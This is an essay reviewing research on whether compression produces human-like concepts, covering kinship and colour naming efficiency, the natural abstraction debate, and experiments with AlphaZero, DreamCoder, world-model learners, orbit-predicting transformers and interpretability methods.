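The study compared how speakers of 487 languages with complete records name 56 relatives, 24 in a woman's family tree and 32 in a man's. These relatives range from grandparents to grandchildren but don't include cousins. There are about 10^55 ways to sort them into named groups, and the languages use 410 of those ways.

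Kemp and Regier measured complexity by counting the rules in the shortest set of definitions that covers all of a language's kinship terms. The rules combine basic concepts such as *parent* and *female*. "Mother" takes one rule (a parent who is female), and "grandmother" takes one more (the mother of a parent). English needs 15 rules. Northern Paiute, an indigenous language of the western United States, needs 24, and its speakers make distinctions that English speakers don't. For example, women and men use different words for their grandchildren.

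They measured informativeness by how many more bits a listener needs after hearing the word. If pᵢ is the probability that the speaker means relative i, the cost is

cost(i) = −log₂(pᵢ / total probability of all the relatives with that name).

If a woman says "my grandmother" and is equally likely to mean either of two people, the listener needs one more bit of information to know which. A single word for all 24 relatives in her family tree would be very simple, but the listener would need about 4.6 more bits if she mentioned them all equally often. Kemp and Regier estimated how often people actually refer to each type of relative by counting phrases such as "my grandmother" in large collections of English and German text.

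They compared the real systems with a large sample of invented ones, then with all 830 million systems that use only categories found in more than two real systems. Both times, most real systems were close to the best possible trade-off, where a system can become simpler only by becoming less informative. Real systems also usually beat scrambled versions of themselves. One scrambled version swapped the names for a person's siblings with the names for their mother's siblings.

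These results depend on which concepts Kemp and Regier treated as basic when they counted rules. They took these concepts, which include *parent* and *female*, from earlier studies of kinship and didn't count rules for defining them. If the basic concept were instead the share of genes that two relatives have in common, a single rule could define one word for parents, children and full siblings, who all share about half, but "mother" would need a longer definition. The invariance theorem doesn't remove this dependence, because an interpreter between the two sets of concepts could easily be longer than an entire kinship system, which has only 15 or 24 rules. Still, sex and descent are hardly arbitrary choices, since a biologist would need both to describe a family of wolves.

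Levinson (2012) pointed out that social functions and descent from earlier cultures also shape kinship systems. Kemp and Regier accept that kinship terms tend to fit local customs of marriage and residence. If many of the 487 languages inherited their systems from a common ancestor, they provide fewer than 487 independent tests, although the anthropologist who compiled the records tried to leave out closely related languages with similar systems.

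### Names for colours

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues applied a similar idea to colour in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018). Their main data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips. They also used data from English.

In their model, a speaker sees a chip and has a slightly blurred colour M in mind, which covers the chip and its close neighbours. The speaker says a word W, and the listener uses it to guess the actual colour U. The complexity of a language is I(M;W), the number of bits the word carries about what the speaker had in mind. Its accuracy is I(W;U), the number of bits the word gives the listener about the colour. An efficient language minimises

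I(M;W) − β × I(W;U),

where β is the weight on accuracy. With one word for every colour, both quantities are zero. With a separate word for each of the 330 chips, the complexity is about 8.4 bits if speakers mention them all equally often. Theory sets a limit on how accurate a language of any given complexity can be.

Real languages come close to this limit. The best-fitting β averages 1.03, and languages fall short of the optimum by an average of 0.18 bits. To check that the test wasn't too easy, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language by shifting all its colour categories around the colour wheel. 93% of the real languages did better than all of their variants. If the shifts made no difference, only about 1 in 40 (2.5%) would.

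The theory also predicts that categories have soft edges, where speakers name colours inconsistently, and the survey shows this. It is less accurate for languages with the simplest colour vocabularies. It predicts that a yellow category appears first, followed by black, white and red, but those languages have black, white and red without a dominant yellow.

Two of the inputs to this calculation come from humans. The first is the difference between colours, measured in CIELAB, a colour space that approximates human vision. The second is how often speakers talk about each colour, which the researchers inferred from the naming data. To check that this wasn't circular, they tested the estimate on languages they hadn't used to make it. When they instead assumed that speakers talk about every colour equally often, the average shortfall rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 bits. But the mismatch between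 the predicted and real categories rose from 0.18 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

The result of the shifting test depends heavily on these inputs. If the colour space were perfectly symmetrical around the wheel, and speakers needed all colours equally often, every shifted language would score the same as the original. Real languages score better because human colour space is lopsided, at least for these chips, and because speakers need some colours more than others.

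### Later tests of the colour result

*Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (2022) reports a successful replication using the same survey and the same model, so it confirms the calculation more than it tests the theory. It also points out that the theory doesn't explain why languages cluster at the simple end of the range when more complex systems would be just as efficient.

*Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) replaced the people with pairs of neural networks. One network received a color chip and sent one of 1,024 words to the other, which had to choose between that chip and a different one. In 60 successful runs, the networks' vocabularies were about as simple as those of human languages and about as close to the theoretical limit. When the researchers let the networks send increasingly continuous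 signals instead of separate words, the codes became more complex and eventually stopped being efficient.

Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that efficient colour naming doesn't depend on human biology and may be a general property of communication with discrete words. This seems right about efficiency, but it doesn't extend to the particular colour categories, because the networks received every chip as a point in CIELAB, a colour space modelled on human perception. A network given a different representation of the spectrum could be equally efficient with categories that no person would recognise. The same applies to *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023), in which networks learned words from an earlier generation and also used them to communicate, and again developed efficient colour names.

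A fairer test of what the world contributes would leave out human vision. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* describes an attempt at this using photographs of 91 kinds of object. The task was to identify an object, such as an apple or a banana, from its average colour, using as few colour classes as possible. The method had "some success" in finding colour classes, with some acknowledged shortcomings. People still chose what to photograph and label, and the cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of cone.

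People in different places also need to talk about different things. According to the abstract of a study in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, words for snow and ice vary between languages partly because speakers differ in how much they need to talk about snow and ice. *On the Optimality of Discrete Object Naming* (2025) reviews evidence of the same kind of efficiency in how people name kin, colours and objects in general.

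### How much a compressor would have to be told

The colour results are good evidence for a link between compression and human categories. Given a model of human vision and a model of what people need to talk about, a short calculation produces something close to the colour words of real languages. The results also show where the gap is, because someone would have to add those two models to S to get those words.

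By a rough estimate, the gap for colour is small, at around 10,000 bits, which is less than a page of text. The standard description of human colour vision consists of three curves, which take about 5,000 bits if we record each at 81 wavelengths with 20 bits per value. Recording the need for each of 330 chips at ten bits each takes another 3,300. Some formulas and a value for β make up the rest.

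The gap may be far larger for other concepts. Another commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post thought "tree" was a much better candidate for a natural abstraction than "justice". Game theory might account for part of justice, but the human concept probably also depends on social instincts that evolved through a long series of accidents and that no standard table lists.

The evidence is also less relevant to Ruthenis's claim than it first appears. These studies show that colour words are efficient as an extremely lossy code, but they provide no evidence that "red" belongs in the shortest lossless description of anything. They also study words, which Wentworth has remarked don't match concepts one to one. An English speaker uses "grandmother" for both a mother's mother and a father's mother, but still knows the difference.

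### Whether abstractions are natural at all

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood argued that when two minds share abstractions, the reason is almost entirely that the minds are alike. They need similar senses, similar surroundings, and similar limits on size and memory. In his examples, a system with a black-and-white camera won't learn "blue", someone who has never encountered a laptop won't have the concept, and a tarantula won't understand "Bulgaria".

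Harwood's most interesting condition for two agents to share abstractions is that they have similar goals. He imagined a game on a board of 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white, in which a player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. Player A scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Player B scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle. A player with unlimited memory could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels. If the players' programs have to be short, A's will probably use "top half" and B's will probably use "rim". Both players form abstractions to keep their programs short, but which abstraction each forms depends on its goal.

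If the hypothesis requires all four conditions, Harwood thought, it comes dangerously close to the claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

Wentworth accepted only the condition about surroundings. He replied that minds with different senses can still converge, but they need to be more capable. For example, people can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once science had advanced far enough. He said that a failure to converge across different goals and limits would be a classic way to falsify the hypothesis. His own condition is that the goals must reward general-purpose ability and the system must achieve it. Weaker or narrower minds will use only some of the natural abstractions.

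Wentworth also allows for other ways of thinking. A mind could reason correctly without natural abstractions by simulating everything at the quantum level, which would take an enormous amount of computation, or by learning from exponentially more data. A mind could also use abstractions that don't fit the world, but its predictions would then be wrong. On his view, reasoning that is both correct and efficient has to use the natural abstractions.

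Wentworth rules out quantum-level simulation because it takes too much computation. This is a reasonable defence of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it doesn't support the compression claim. Kolmogorov complexity (K) doesn't count computing time, so the simulation could still be the shortest description of the world.

Harwood's pixel game is also weaker evidence against Wentworth's view than it looks, because the board has no structure that favours one grouping over another. The pixels start out random and don't affect each other, so a compressor given a collection of starting boards would find no groups at all. A gas does have such structure. Someone asked Wentworth whether pressure would still be a natural abstraction for a person who cared only about the position of one particular molecule. He said it would, if the person had to predict that position from data taken a good while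 earlier. Pressure, temperature and volume contain nearly all the information in the gas's earlier state that helps predict its later one, whatever anyone wants to know. So an unusual goal makes little difference where the world has a strong structure of its own.

One reader suggested putting both players on the same board. Each would then have to predict what the other was about to flip, so both would need the concepts "top half" and "rim". This is a neat answer to the claim that minds must share goals, though it works by making the players part of each other's surroundings.

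Harwood also offered to take any proposed abstraction and design a mind that lacks it. He probably could, but this would only show that no abstraction is universal, and the hypothesis is about a wide variety of minds, not every possible mind. Alex Altair, another agent-foundations researcher, had a more promising idea. He suggested that small changes in a mind's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, and that a large change in abstractions might require exponentially different goals. Nobody in the discussion knew of any work testing this.

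### Differences between cultures

A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post argued that if people with nearly identical brains end up with different concepts, non-human minds should differ even more. The commenter pointed to languages, cultures and academic fields that divide up the same subject differently, and to ancient societies that had no concept of zero. They accepted that useful abstractions exist but doubted that each subject has a single set of them.

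Edwin Hutchins described in 1995 how traditional navigators in Micronesia track a voyage between two islands. They think of the canoe as stationary and imagine a third island, off to one side, sliding backwards beneath the stars. This third island sometimes doesn't exist, though some Western anthropologists took it for an emergency refuge. The navigators found it very hard to understand a chart drawn from an overhead view.

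Both methods track the changing direction from the boat to a fixed point, and a physicist could convert one into the other in a line of algebra. This resembles the strings a, b and c, where two equally short descriptions store different pieces of the same information. So the case is evidence against the idea that S picks out one set of concepts, but not against a shared S. It also shows that people can find even a very short conversion difficult.

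Wentworth answers such cases by arguing that natural abstractions form a discrete set. Culture and values influence which ones a mind picks up, but they don't create a continuous range of slightly different concepts of a tree. He compares this with sorting points that lie in six clear clusters. One method might find all six, and a cruder one might merge them into two or three, but no method finds something halfway between. Another commenter disagreed and expected concepts to vary smoothly with small changes in a mind's values, senses and training.

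The colour data partly support each of them. As β rises in the model of Zaslavsky and colleagues, new categories appear at definite values of β, but each begins weakly. Agarabi and Dyimini both have six major colour categories, for example, but blue is well established in Dyimini, while Agarabi speakers still agree on it much less. Colour may be an unusually hard case for Wentworth, since the spectrum has no gaps to divide it into clusters.

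Legal concepts are harder to judge. American law once held that a landowner owned everything above the land to an indefinite height, but this changed when aeroplanes arrived. A commenter saw this as a concept changing to suit people's goals. Wentworth thought only the definition had changed, because people are bad at putting their concepts into words. It's hard to see what evidence could decide between them, since nearly any change in a concept could be described as a better definition of the old one.

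### Models that people can share

Communication may influence how people model the world, as well as which words they choose. Solomonoff's ideal learner predicts its own stream of observations, so its model of the world could be organised entirely around itself. Two such learners in one room would see every object from different angles, and their models might have little in common. One commenter suggested that people build objective models, which describe a room from no one's point of view, largely because they have to talk to each other. An ideal learner has no such incentive, and people may expect it to discover physics and then work out where it is standing only because clever people think that way.

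Wentworth called this an interesting point that he hadn't considered. He guessed that even ideal learners in a realistic environment might still rely mostly on concepts that different minds can share.

A compressor with data from many observers would have a similar incentive without talking to anyone. Suppose a description of a room takes 50,000 bits, and a camera's position and direction take 100. Describing a single photograph directly could easily take fewer bits than describing the room. But for 1,000 photographs, the room and all the camera positions and directions take 150,000 bits, or 150 per photograph, which is almost certainly less than describing each one separately. If Ruthenis's dataset is as varied as he wants, the commenter's worry is less serious for a compressor trained on it than for a learner with data from a single observer.

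### Regularities that people have no concept for

There are two kinds of gap, and one consists of parts of S that no person has noticed. Chess is a good place to look for these because people have studied it for centuries and machines now play it far better than they do. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its neural network, so much of its knowledge overlaps with ours.

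Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the part that doesn't overlap. They represented a concept as a list of numbers v, which assigns a score to the network's internal activity z in any position. For each concept, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered, and required that

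v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

at every step. Among the lists that satisfied this, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most of the entries zero.

The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts for novelty and teachability. To look for new concepts, they ran 17,184 positions through the network and compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games produced activity that varied in more independent directions than the grandmasters' games did. The researchers kept concepts that depended on the extra directions, provided that another AI system with no prior knowledge of the concept improved faster after seeing examples of it.

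Finally, they showed examples to four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most strong players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack on a weakened black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and starts to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. After studying AlphaZero's choices, the grandmasters seemed to get better at finding such moves.

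Four players are too few to establish how well the method works, and their improvement was measured by how often they agreed with AlphaZero. Still, the result suggests some gaps in human knowledge aren't permanent. But Schut and colleagues had discarded any concept that another system couldn't learn from examples, so we can't infer from the experiment how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn. The remaining concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual human principles, and the researchers found it hard to name them without oversimplifying.

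Chess also illustrates the problem with premise 3. The shortest program that lists the correct result of every position would contain only the rules and an exhaustive search, not the concepts that grandmasters or AlphaZero use.

### Concepts with nothing behind them

Conversely, some human concepts correspond to nothing in S. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. The concept still tracked a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because the chemists used it to group burning with the rusting of metals, and the two are in fact the same kind of process. Including phlogiston wouldn't help compress data that contained only measurements of gases and metals. If the data also included the chemists' letters, predicting what they wrote would require the concept.

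Some concepts are missing from S because they are about the thinker. Eliezer Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised if an AI system had distinct thoughts about electrons. But he doubts that it would have a concept like "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment and the system may have nothing that corresponds to effort. This is especially a problem for Ruthenis, who wants his compressor's output to be easy for people to understand. If Yudkowsky is right, a perfect description of S wouldn't contain that standard, and people would have to supply it themselves.

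## What programs and networks trained to compress have learned

Program induction is the branch of AI that searches automatically for programs that fit data. One commenter on Ruthenis's agenda thought that building his compressor would take a revolution in this field, or even a complete solution to its central problem. Ruthenis replied that he planned to start from other ideas, including natural abstractions and information theory, rather than improve the field's existing tools. But those tools provide some of the best evidence about what compression produces in practice. Neural networks also provide evidence, because they compress data in a looser sense when they learn to predict it.

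None of these systems is known to reach the shortest description of its data, so an unreadable output doesn't refute the compression claim. A better compressor might have found something readable. A readable output doesn't establish the claim either if people supplied the concepts through the data, the programming language or a language model that wrote the code. The experiments can test a weaker claim, that rewarding short descriptions tends to produce readable parts when people have supplied very little.

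### A library that grows by compression

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes the system closest to Ruthenis's picture. Without using a language model, the system learns to solve small programming tasks given as examples, such as unsorted lists paired with their sorted versions. It starts with a few basic functions and repeats three stages. First, it searches for a program to solve each task. Then it rewrites the solutions to expose shared pieces, and adds a piece to its library if this shortens the library and solutions combined. Finally, it trains a neural network to guide the next search, using tasks it has solved and random programs built from the library.

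Suppose one task is to double every number in a list and another is to subtract one from every number. Written with basic functions, both solutions contain the same instructions for going through a list item by item. DreamCoder separated out these instructions, which programmers call `map`, and this made both solutions shorter. It had to consider about 10^14 possible rewritings of these two small programs.

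On a set of 218 list problems, half of them reserved for testing, the system learned to filter a list. It used filtering to find the largest number, then built on that to find the second largest, third largest and so on, and finally to sort the list. The sorting program makes five function calls, compared with 32 when written in the starting language. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the 32-call version would take more than 10^72 years. Each step builds on the earlier ones, much like Ruthenis's chunks.

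DreamCoder also received numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, with only arithmetic and some general list functions to start from. After eight rounds it had learned 93% of them, or about 56. Its library contained vector sums, inner products and a general inverse-square pattern, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law for electric charges:

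gravity: F = G m₁m₂/r²

electric force: F = k q₁q₂/r²

The two laws have the same form, so stating the form once saves space. To check that compression was responsible for such results, Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of DreamCoder that stored whole solutions in the library without compressing them. The full system solved more new problems than these versions in every domain where the researchers compared them.

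However, the 60 laws in DreamCoder's physics experiment came from revision sheets for American exams, so people had already divided the physics into short formulas and chosen the quantities in each. DreamCoder didn't have to discover mass or charge by watching objects move. The experiment shows that a compressor can turn a collection of human formulas into a library of human mathematics, which is much easier than finding those formulas in raw data. Similarly, when DreamCoder learned to draw 160 pictures, its library included routines for polygons, circles and spirals because the pictures belonged to those families.

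The division into tasks also made the library useful. DreamCoder needed a separate program for each law, so it could save space by storing an idea that several laws shared in the library. The short program for the circular road has no repeated code, so a library would not shorten it.

Another DreamCoder run provides some evidence that the starting language matters less than a critic might fear. Ellis and colleagues gave it a minimal set of functions from the 1959 version of Lisp and 20 exercises typical of introductory programming courses. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved all 20 and rebuilt `map` and other list functions, including ones that the physics run had started with. This fits Ruthenis's expectation that a compressor would use its first language to define a better one. But programming courses set exercises that suit those functions, so the choice of exercises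 may have favoured them.

### World-models written by language models

More recent systems produce readable models of whole video games. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines many small programs, each predicting part of what happens next. Earlier systems searched for one large program to predict everything, and according to the paper, that search kept them from getting much beyond simple grid worlds. *PoE-World* learned models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from brief demonstrations, and a planning program could then use those models on levels it had not seen.

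OneLife, which Khan, Prasad and colleagues presented in *One Life to Learn* (2026), learns from a single attempt at a survival game called Crafter. Its model is a set of laws, each with a condition and an effect. One law might apply whenever there is a zombie and predict that it will probably move towards the player. If several laws predict the same thing, OneLife multiplies their probabilities after raising each to a power θ that serves as the law's weight:

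p(v) ∝ φ₁(v)^θ₁ × φ₂(v)^θ₂ × …

Here v is a possible outcome and φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives it. Suppose one law gives a zombie an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of moving right, while another gives 60% and 40%. If both weights are 1, the products are 0.48 for left and 0.08 for right, which normalize to about 86% and 14%. A law with a weight of 0 has no effect. OneLife beat a version of PoE-World in 16 of 23 scenarios that tested whether the model could pick out the true next state.

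The laws are easy to read, but in both systems a language model writes them. A model trained on human text and code would probably write a law about zombies whether or not that was the shortest way to describe the game. The game state in OneLife is also already divided into objects with names like `zombie.position`. Khan and colleagues instruct the language model to propose simple laws that each change as few attributes as possible, so they ask directly for the modular structure that Ruthenis hopes compression will produce. They also point out that PoE-World relied on hand-designed program writers for particular kinds of interaction.

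Khan and colleagues describe the state in Python and JSON, a common data format, because language models handled these much more easily than PDDL, a specialised language for planning problems. They suspect the probabilistic version of PDDL was especially difficult because it is rare in training data. Researchers who measured description length in this format would be using a language that the model writing their programs had already learned from people.

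OneLife also sets its weights by how well the laws predict, not by how short they are. It is therefore good evidence that a readable world-model can make useful predictions in a fairly complicated game, but almost no evidence that the shortest model would be readable.

### Programs learned from raw observations

*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents NEO, a system that works without a language model. NEO is given pairs of observations, one from before a change and one from after. A neural network picks a symbol from a fixed set, applies it to the first observation, and keeps applying symbols to the result until it matches the second. The symbols start with no meaning, and each acquires an effect during training. The training data doesn't label which operations produced a change or which pairs involve the same operations.

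In the simplest experiment, an object on a 10 × 10 grid moved up, down, left or right, up to three times between observations. NEO trained on a third of the possible combinations. It then had to work out a program from one pair of observations and apply it to an object in a different position. It succeeded 93% of the time on new combinations of up to three moves, and about 85% of the time on longer sequences of up to eight. Another network, which represented each whole change with a single symbol, scored 98% on familiar combinations and 0% on new ones.

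Baek and colleagues include a penalty for long programs. After each step k, they multiply the remaining error by λ^k, and they keep the program length with the lowest result:

best k = the k that minimises λ^k × error(k).

If λ is 1.2, a two-step program beats a one-step program only if its error is less than 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the one-step program's error. If λ is 1, length carries no penalty, and if λ is 0.8, longer programs have an advantage.

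The penalty did not help NEO find the basic moves. With λ at 1 or 0.8, it recovered all four. With λ at 1.2, its score for matching the true moves fell from 1.00 to 0.21, and its success on new combinations fell to 16%. Baek and colleagues explain that a strong penalty favors using one symbol for a whole combination, such as "left, then down".

The penalty counts the symbols in a program but not the space needed to define what each symbol does, which weakens this result as evidence against the compression claim. A separate symbol for "left, then down" makes some programs shorter but adds a definition. DreamCoder counts both programs and definitions, and a version of NEO that did the same might keep the simple moves. Still, the success at λ = 1 must have come from other parts of the design. One was a rule that every intermediate step had to correspond to a possible observation. Without this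 rule, the score for matching the true moves fell to 0.002.

People wrote the hidden programs out of four familiar moves, and the experiment counted as a success if NEO found those moves, although the input didn't name any human concepts. Baek and colleagues warn that the method doesn't guarantee that its operations match human concepts or real causes. A test on data from a natural process whose parts nobody designed would be more informative.

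*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, harder test from the same research group. Each observation is a grid of 15 × 15 coloured cells. At each step, a hidden program selects one or more objects and changes them, for example by rotating or filling them. Some sequences of steps recur often, so a learner that stored them in a library would have an advantage. The test has eight levels of increasing difficulty, and a learner must solve 80% of the tasks at one level to reach the next.

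NEO reached the second level when the grids contained one object and failed the first when they contained several. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI that had no training on the observations, scored between 51% and 64% on the first level. A different learner, given the true operations in advance, cleared all eight levels of the simplest version. Baek and colleagues take this as a sign that discovering the operations is a major source of difficulty when the grids contain only one object.

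In about a quarter of the simplest tasks with several objects, NEO made the right change to the wrong object. In one case, the hidden program changed the first object in reading order, while NEO changed the rightmost one. Both rules are short and fitted the examples perfectly, so a preference for brevity wouldn't reliably choose between them. The learner would need other observations to determine which kind of rule applies in this world.

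### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network that predicts data well can also compress it, because an ideal code uses few bits for events to which the network assigns a high probability. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether such a network also learns the laws behind the data. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. The input was only numbers. The predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

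Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they did the same with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

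The network was far from the shortest description of its data. Its 109 million parameters take about 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each. A page of code that simulates gravity might take 20,000 bits, and would predict the planets just as well once it had their starting positions and velocities. Training rewarded accurate predictions but did not penalize the network's size. The result is therefore strong evidence that good prediction alone isn't enough to produce a simple law, but it doesn't show what a compressor would find if the length of its model were also penalized.

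The test was also harder than it looks. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its path is almost independent of that mass, just as heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. Vafa and colleagues also left out the planets' pull on one another. The sun's wobble could reveal a planet's mass, but the positions were recorded in steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, and even Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 times that distance. So the network had very little information about the planet's mass, which it needed to predict the force, while the comparison model received the mass directly. This may explain part of the failure. The network also did poorly on a broader test with 100 other functions of the masses, positions and velocities.

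An ideal compressor might not have found "force" in these data either. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses before Newton explained them, and a program based on ellipses could be about as short as one based on forces. Newton's law becomes more useful when the data also include falling apples, tides and comets. This supports Ruthenis's demand for varied data, since a concept that saves no space in one dataset may save a lot in a larger one.

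Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the moves of Othello, a board game in which players place black and white pieces. The networks usually predicted legal moves. But when the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, the boards it produced often had the wrong pieces but allowed the same next moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to treat different boards as similar if they allowed the same moves. As in Harwood's pixel game, the usefulness of this summary depends on the task, since it works well for predicting the next move but poorly for working out who is winning.

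### Human categories in language models

Language models can be compared more directly with human concepts. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 40 models using data from three classic psychology experiments, in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, for example whether a robin is a typical bird. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so the researchers could treat words as points in space and group nearby ones together.

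The models' groups broadly matched the human categories. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the best layers scored about 0.55 on average. BERT-large reached 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size. But the models did much worse at predicting which members of a category people find typical. For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2.

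Shani and colleagues then scored each way of grouping the words by

L = I(X;C) + β × distortion,

where lower is better. I(X;C) is the mutual information between an item X and its group C, and distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The models' groups always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively while people keep less efficient categories that are richer in meaning.

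That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers measured distance in the models' own space. They formed the models' groups with k-means, which works by reducing this kind of distortion, so human categories were very likely to score worse. Human categories came close to the optimum in the colour studies, which measured distance with a model of human vision. A fairer test would use a measure of similarity that neither set of categories had been built to fit.

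The broad agreement is also unsurprising, because the models learned from human text. People write about robins and sparrows in similar sentences, so representing the two words similarly helps a network predict those sentences. Older methods such as Word2Vec, which learn only from which words appear near each other, matched human categories about as well as many modern models. As with "kidney" in the Pile, the result mainly shows that human categories help to compress human writing.

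The same problem affects evidence that networks come to resemble each other. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that different networks are converging on a shared model of reality. They found that better language models agreed more closely with vision models about which items are similar, although the agreement was still low. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that larger networks can score higher on the usual measures just because of their size. After correcting for this, much of the apparent overall convergence disappeared, but networks still tended to agree about which items were close neighbours. Even real agreement is weak evidence for the compression claim, because people took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose what to include in both. The networks may agree because these data represent the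 world accurately, or only because they learned from the same human choices.

### Whether language models already contain the structure

The evidence is mixed for Ruthenis's suggestion that large language models already contain roughly the right structure. They clearly contain something close to many human categories. But the orbit experiment shows that a network can predict very well without using the simple law behind its data, so a model's accurate predictions can't establish that it contains a tidy hierarchy.

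Language models learned their concepts from people, which helps if Ruthenis only wants a readable store of knowledge. This is a problem only if he cites those concepts as evidence that the shortest description of the world would contain them.

One way to test the claim is to take a trained network apart. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) proposes a method for this that looks for the shortest description of the network's mechanisms. The method splits the network's parameters into pieces that add up to the original, and aims to use as few pieces as possible for any one input and to keep each piece simple. For example, a layer that is a 1,000 × 1,000 table takes a million numbers to write out, while the simplest kind of piece, the product of one column and one row, takes only 2,000. If a typical input needs five such pieces, 10,000 numbers are enough to describe what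 the layer does with that input.

Like condensation, this favours descriptions in which a few pieces are enough for a typical question. In small artificial networks whose mechanisms were already known, the method found pieces that matched those mechanisms well. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach more practical by randomly weakening the pieces that should not matter for a given input and checking that the output stays the same. These results suggest that searching for short explanations can reveal a network's real parts, at least in simple cases. They don't show that the parts of a large language model would be human-usable abstractions, since a piece could be simple as a table of numbers yet do something nobody has a word for.

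Ruthenis's related claim, that translating this structure would take a roughly fixed amount of work, is harder to defend. The program that splits up a network may stay the same length however large the network is, but the number of pieces to interpret will probably grow. If a network had 100,000 pieces and a person needed ten minutes to understand each, interpreting them all would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Another language model could write the explanations, but someone would still have to check them because the model would probably use human terms even where they fitted badly.

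The length of the translation also depends on what the network has learned. The researchers needed a different formula to explain the orbit network's answers for each sample, and none of the formulas would have helped a reader understand the next. If the network had used Newton's law, one formula would have explained its answers for every solar system. The translation of a network like this gets longer with every new kind of case. Its length could stay roughly fixed only if the network had already found a few general rules that cover nearly everything it has learned.
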